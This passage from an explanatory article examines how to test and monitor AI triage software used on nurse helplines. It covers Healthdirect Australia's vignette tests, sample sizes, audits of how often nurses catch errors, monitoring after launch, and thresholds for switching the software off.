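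That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Two extra errors could easily be chance, but chance could also have hidden a much bigger difference. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in under-triage would run from about 11 percentage points lower to 19 points higher. To show that one program is no worse than another, researchers normally decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then test enough cases to rule out anything larger. The Healthdirect paper gives no such margin. If the margin were five points and both programs had a true under-triage rate of 15%, a test would need about 800 cases per program to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference. Running the same cases through both could reduce that number, but 47 would still be far too few.

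The paper also breaks down errors by urgency only for the new program, so readers cannot tell whether the old program missed more or fewer than three of the 13 emergencies. Only one person entered each case, although the researchers noticed that testers entered different things.

The second round of the test is a useful model for later updates. Healthdirect had sent 11 wrong results to Infermedica, which makes the new program. On retesting, the program gave the expected disposition for seven of these cases, including malaria and a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The other four results were unchanged, and one was for a kidney stone that should have counted as an emergency. A program can pass a case its maker has just studied without improving on similar ones, so the 30 cases that Healthdirect's medical team added for the second round were the fairer test. The team chose them to cover common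 reasons for calling, rare conditions in which delay is dangerous, and patients of different ages.

Luckraj and colleagues describe vignettes as a first step. They planned to interview nurses about using the software and then to monitor it in routine use.

### How many cases are enough

If a test finds no severe under-triage in 300 urgent cases, the true rate could still be up to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3 divided by the number of cases.

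| Severe errors | Urgent cases | Observed rate | Upper 95% limit | Calls needed if 8% are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% | 625 |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 9.1% | 625 |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% | 3,750 |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 2.6% | 3,750 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 37,500 |

One error in 50 cases is an observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 10% (the upper limit is 9.1% in the table and 10.6% by the two-sided method that many journals use). ALLMTS made about this many errors in its comparison with nurses, so its score of 0.98 is much less precise than it looks.

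The last column matters because urgent cases are a small part of a nurse line's work. In the English records, hospitals admitted 8% of patients within 24 hours. If 8% of a line's calls are urgent, it will need 3,750 calls (300 ÷ 0.08) to find 300 urgent ones, or about 4,100 to be fairly sure of finding that many. If only 2% are urgent, it will need 15,000 calls to find 300.

Healthdirect's helpline receives 3,750 calls in about a day, so collecting them is easy, but establishing which were urgent is slow. If experts spend 15 minutes reviewing each recording, the work will take about 940 hours. They cannot review only the calls that the software marked as urgent, because the emergencies it missed are among the others.

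The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Running one vignette 300 times with small changes mostly shows how the software handles that vignette. Even 300 different cases can be misleading if their mix differs from the calls the service receives, since software that handles chest pain in adults well may still handle fever in babies badly.

### Simulated callers and silent running

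Simulated callers, like the actors in the Dutch study, can test the whole conversation. A service can use the same script with a nurse alone, a nurse using the software and an AI interviewer. It can also vary the accent, language or background noise, or have the caller play a relative instead of the patient.

In silent running, the service runs the software on real calls but hides its output from staff and patients. The nurse works as usual, and reviewers later compare her disposition with the software's. If the two disagree on 17% of 3,750 calls, the reviewers have about 640 disagreements to judge. They also need to review a random sample of the calls on which the two agreed, because both can miss the same emergency.

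Silent running works well for software that reads a nurse's notes or answers. It is much less informative about an AI interviewer, because the nurse has chosen the questions and the recording cannot show whether the AI would have asked better ones or failed to ask about the pain. Testing an AI interviewer therefore also requires simulated callers.

Hiding the software's output from the nurse also creates an ethical problem. Suppose the nurse tells a man to stay at home while the software recommends an ambulance. If the service discovers this three months later, it may have allowed a preventable death for the sake of research. To prevent this, a clinician could check any large disagreement within minutes and phone the caller if necessary. The researchers should still record the nurse's original disposition as her answer, because recording the corrected one would overstate her accuracy.

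### Measuring the nurse's catch rate

Even a perfect measurement of the software's errors would not show how many of them the nurse corrects. In the earlier formula for the errors that remain after review, c is the share of the software's errors that she corrects, and d is the share of correct urgent recommendations that she wrongly lowers. A service can measure both by having a second clinician triage a sample of recorded calls without seeing the software's recommendation or the first nurse's decision.

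The sample must include calls in which the nurse accepted the recommendation. In a fictional month of 10,000 calls, nurses raise the urgency of 1,000 and accept 7,000 recommendations of non-urgent care. Reviewers listen to 200 of the raised calls and find six in which the nurse corrected real under-triage, which suggests 30 in all. They also listen to 700 of the accepted calls and find two patients who needed urgent care, which suggests 20. The estimated catch rate is

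30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only the two missed patients that reviewers found. They could have found two by chance if the true number was anywhere from about 2 to 72, so the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to more than 90%. To narrow that range, reviewers would have to listen to thousands of uneventful calls.

The rate of wrongly lowered recommendations is easier to measure, because the relevant calls are few and the computer can list them. If nurses lowered 300 recommendations in a month, reviewers could listen to all of those calls. The two audits of Healthdirect's earlier software had no separate group of calls with lowered recommendations.

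If the reviewers' form scores parts of the call separately, a service can see what to improve as well as how often nurses are wrong. Graversen and colleagues used such a form in Denmark and found that nurses with decision support outscored family doctors on four of ten specific items, all about identifying and exploring the patient's problem.

Real software errors are scarce, so a service can test whether nurses catch them by planting errors in simulated calls. For example, an actor describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the software is set up to recommend a routine appointment. If nurses correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The service should also include correct recommendations, both urgent and non-urgent, so that disagreeing with the software is not always the right response. Planted errors must never appear on a real patient's call.

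Tests with planted errors probably overstate how many real errors nurses catch. A nurse who expects planted errors will check more carefully, and she gets much more practice at finding errors if one call in ten contains a planted one than if she meets a real one every 200 calls. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones. Blind review is more realistic but less precise, so it helps to use both methods.

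A third method compares the software's recommendation and the final disposition with the patient's later diagnosis. The Dutch study *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* did this for people with possible strokes. The software's accuracy was poor to moderate, and nurses' overrides appeared to make triage safer without making it less efficient. This is direct evidence that review can help. However, the study measures the net effect for only one group of complaints, and d can be high even when the net effect is good.

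### Supervised use and the release of low-risk calls

In supervised use, nurses see the software's recommendation and decide every case. Healthdirect Australia piloted Infermedica's software this way in one state. It says the pilot included training for nurses and that their feedback led to improvements in the software. Its public statement gives no error rates from the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the expansion.

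A pilot needs a comparison, because a bad flu season can make safe software look dangerous. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign practices or teams to use the software or not. Where that is impossible, they suggest tracking safety outcomes before and after the software is introduced, both there and at similar sites without it. The trials would have to be large. If 1.5% of calls normally end in a hospital admission after non-urgent advice, as in the English study, detecting a rise to 1.8% would take about 28,000 calls in each group, or about a week of calls to Healthdirect's helpline. Allowing for differences between teams would take more.

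England is planning a wide release of AI triage through the NHS App before its current national evaluation finishes. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month project led by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, due to end in January 2027. The team will interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and experts, observe six to eight practice staff using AI tools, hold five workshops and review the literature. This should show how the tools change a practice's work and which patients struggle to use them.

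The project will not measure how often the tools under-triage. Its literature review excludes studies of accuracy alone, and the evaluation does not focus on metrics, according to the protocol. The review also excludes children, although in the English records children under five made up 36.5% of the patients whom emergency staff considered very urgent after a clinician had given them non-urgent advice. Shaw and colleagues mention a separate three-year study of PATCHS AI, one of the tools in use. Their own project may well improve the design of the NHS App, but the government could not use it as evidence that the app's dispositions are safe.

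If supervised use goes well, a service may want to stop having nurses review some low-risk calls. It has to define these calls before looking at the results, perhaps as those from adults under 60 who have a single minor complaint, give a definite answer to every danger question and are advised to care for themselves at home. Most of the saving in nurses' time comes from callers told to stay at home, but without nurse review, no other safeguard would catch a missed emergency in those calls.

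The standard of evidence must therefore be high. Even if experts check 3,000 calls that meet the definition and find no urgent patient, the true rate could still be 0.1%. If the service released 1,000 such calls a day, software alone could tell one urgent patient a day to stay at home. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many urgent patients the nurses would have missed.

A service should keep sending a random 5% of the released calls to a nurse. At 1,000 calls a day, nurses would check another 3,000 calls in two months. Without that sample, the service would stop learning about its errors once they began to reach patients directly.

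### Monitoring after launch

A good test result applies only to the callers, staff and software at the time of the test, so a service also needs ongoing monitoring. Vainio and colleagues found 13 indicators in research on phone triage, including waiting times, accuracy, patients' compliance with advice, hospital admissions and running costs. None of them measures how many errors nurses catch. A service using AI needs to track that too, and to choose indicators that reveal problems quickly.

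Linking calls to hospital records gives the broadest view, provided the service allows for the records' flaws as a reference standard. Visits after self-care advice deserve attention. Research cited by Sexton and colleagues found that among NHS 111 callers who went to an emergency department within 48 hours of such advice, staff assessed 88% as having urgent needs, and 37% were admitted to hospital. But linkage can be slow: Sexton and colleagues published their results in February 2025 on calls that ended in October 2020. A service needs a regular feed of new records so that it doesn't discover a dangerous update years too late.

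Tran and colleagues showed that linkage is feasible in Australia by linking Healthdirect calls with other records for people aged 45 and over, from a period when the helpline used earlier software. Nurses also asked callers what they had originally intended to do, which could provide a useful warning sign. If many callers who had planned to go to hospital were told to stay at home and went anyway, the service should listen to those calls.

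Phoning a sample of callers 24 to 48 hours later is faster. Suppose a nurse tries to phone 500 people who received self-care advice and reaches 400, of whom four (1%) have been to hospital. If ten of the 100 she could not reach have also been to hospital, the true figure is 14 in 500, or 2.8%. The service has to check hospital records for the people it could not reach, because someone who is very ill is less likely to answer the phone. The follow-up calls also help some patients get care they would otherwise have missed, so good results with the calls in place do not prove that the service could safely stop them.

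Repeat calls are easy to count but hard to interpret. An increase could mean that the advice is getting worse, or that nurses are explaining better when to phone back.

Override rates help a service decide which calls to review. If nurses usually accept 83% of recommendations, a nurse who accepts 200 in a row may have stopped checking them. If nurses raise the urgency of 40% of calls about one complaint but only 10% of other calls, the software probably handles that complaint badly. The service should count raised and lowered recommendations separately, since they have different risks. It should not set a target for how often nurses agree with the software, because they could meet it by ignoring their doubts.

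Comparing triage results between patient groups requires much larger samples. Alamoudi and colleagues give a made-up example in which triage recognises 90% of urgent cases among white patients in the least deprived areas and 69% among ethnic minority patients in the most deprived. They suggest investigating when the gap between groups exceeds five percentage points or any group falls below 80%. But the 69% comes from 55 of 80 patients, and the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 78%. To detect a real gap between 90% and 85%, a service would need about 680 urgent patients in each group. If 8% of calls are urgent, that means about 8,500 calls per group. A small service would have to pool its data with other services. Until it did, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of equal treatment.

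The service should retest the software after every change, using a fixed set of old cases to find anything the update has broken and a new set to check that the maker has not fixed only the familiar cases. It should do the same after changing a protocol, a language model's instructions or the rules that match a level of urgency to local services. When NHS 111 revised its COVID-19 questions in 2020, both kinds of error shifted by more than ten points without any new AI. Each call record should include the exact software version so that investigators can tell which one gave the advice.

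Incident reports can reveal hazards that nobody had logged. Nurses, families and hospitals all need an easy way to report a suspected error, and the reviewer needs the call recording as well as the computer record. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it may rise when staff become more willing to speak up or stay low when hospitals don't know whom to tell.

Healthdirect Australia says it audits a sample of calls, surveys thousands of users a year and constantly monitors its triage software. Its statement does not include the size of the audit sample or the results, and surveys cannot show whether a satisfied caller received the right disposition. The independent review planned for two years after the software's introduction is more promising because it will assess accuracy and safety. However, the institute doing the review also helped to test the software before Healthdirect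 chose it, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper concluding that the software was at least as safe as the old system. A review by people who had no part in the original choice would be more convincing.

### When to switch the software off

A service should decide before launch which results would make it suspend the software, because managers who have already spent the money and promised savings will be tempted to dismiss bad results. Suppose the line takes 10,000 calls a week, and in 1.5% of them the caller normally gets non-urgent advice but is later admitted to hospital. That averages 150 admissions a week, and chance alone will usually keep the number between about 126 and 174. If the service sets its limit at 187, it should get a false alarm about once in 700 weeks. If an update raised the true rate to 2%, the service would have about a five in six chance of reaching the limit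 in the first week for which it had complete records.

This limit would miss a serious fault in a rare complaint. If 100 of the weekly calls concern headaches in pregnancy and the error rate for them triples from 1.5% to 4.5%, the total number of errors rises only from 150 to 153. The service therefore also needs a rule for individual cases. If the software is confirmed to have recommended care at home for a clear emergency even once, the service could suspend it for that complaint until someone finds the cause. This rule would be too harsh for a nurse, who may have made a single slip, but software can repeat the mistake with the next caller who gives the same answers.

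The service also has to name someone who can switch the software off at any hour, and give nurses a way to work without it. This requires keeping an alternative set of protocols, practising with them and having enough nurses on duty or on call. If a service has released 1,000 calls a day from review and cut its staff to match, suspending the software will leave 1,000 more people a day waiting for a nurse. Managers will then have a safety reason to leave faulty software running. The number of nurses a service can call back therefore limits how many calls it can safely release.
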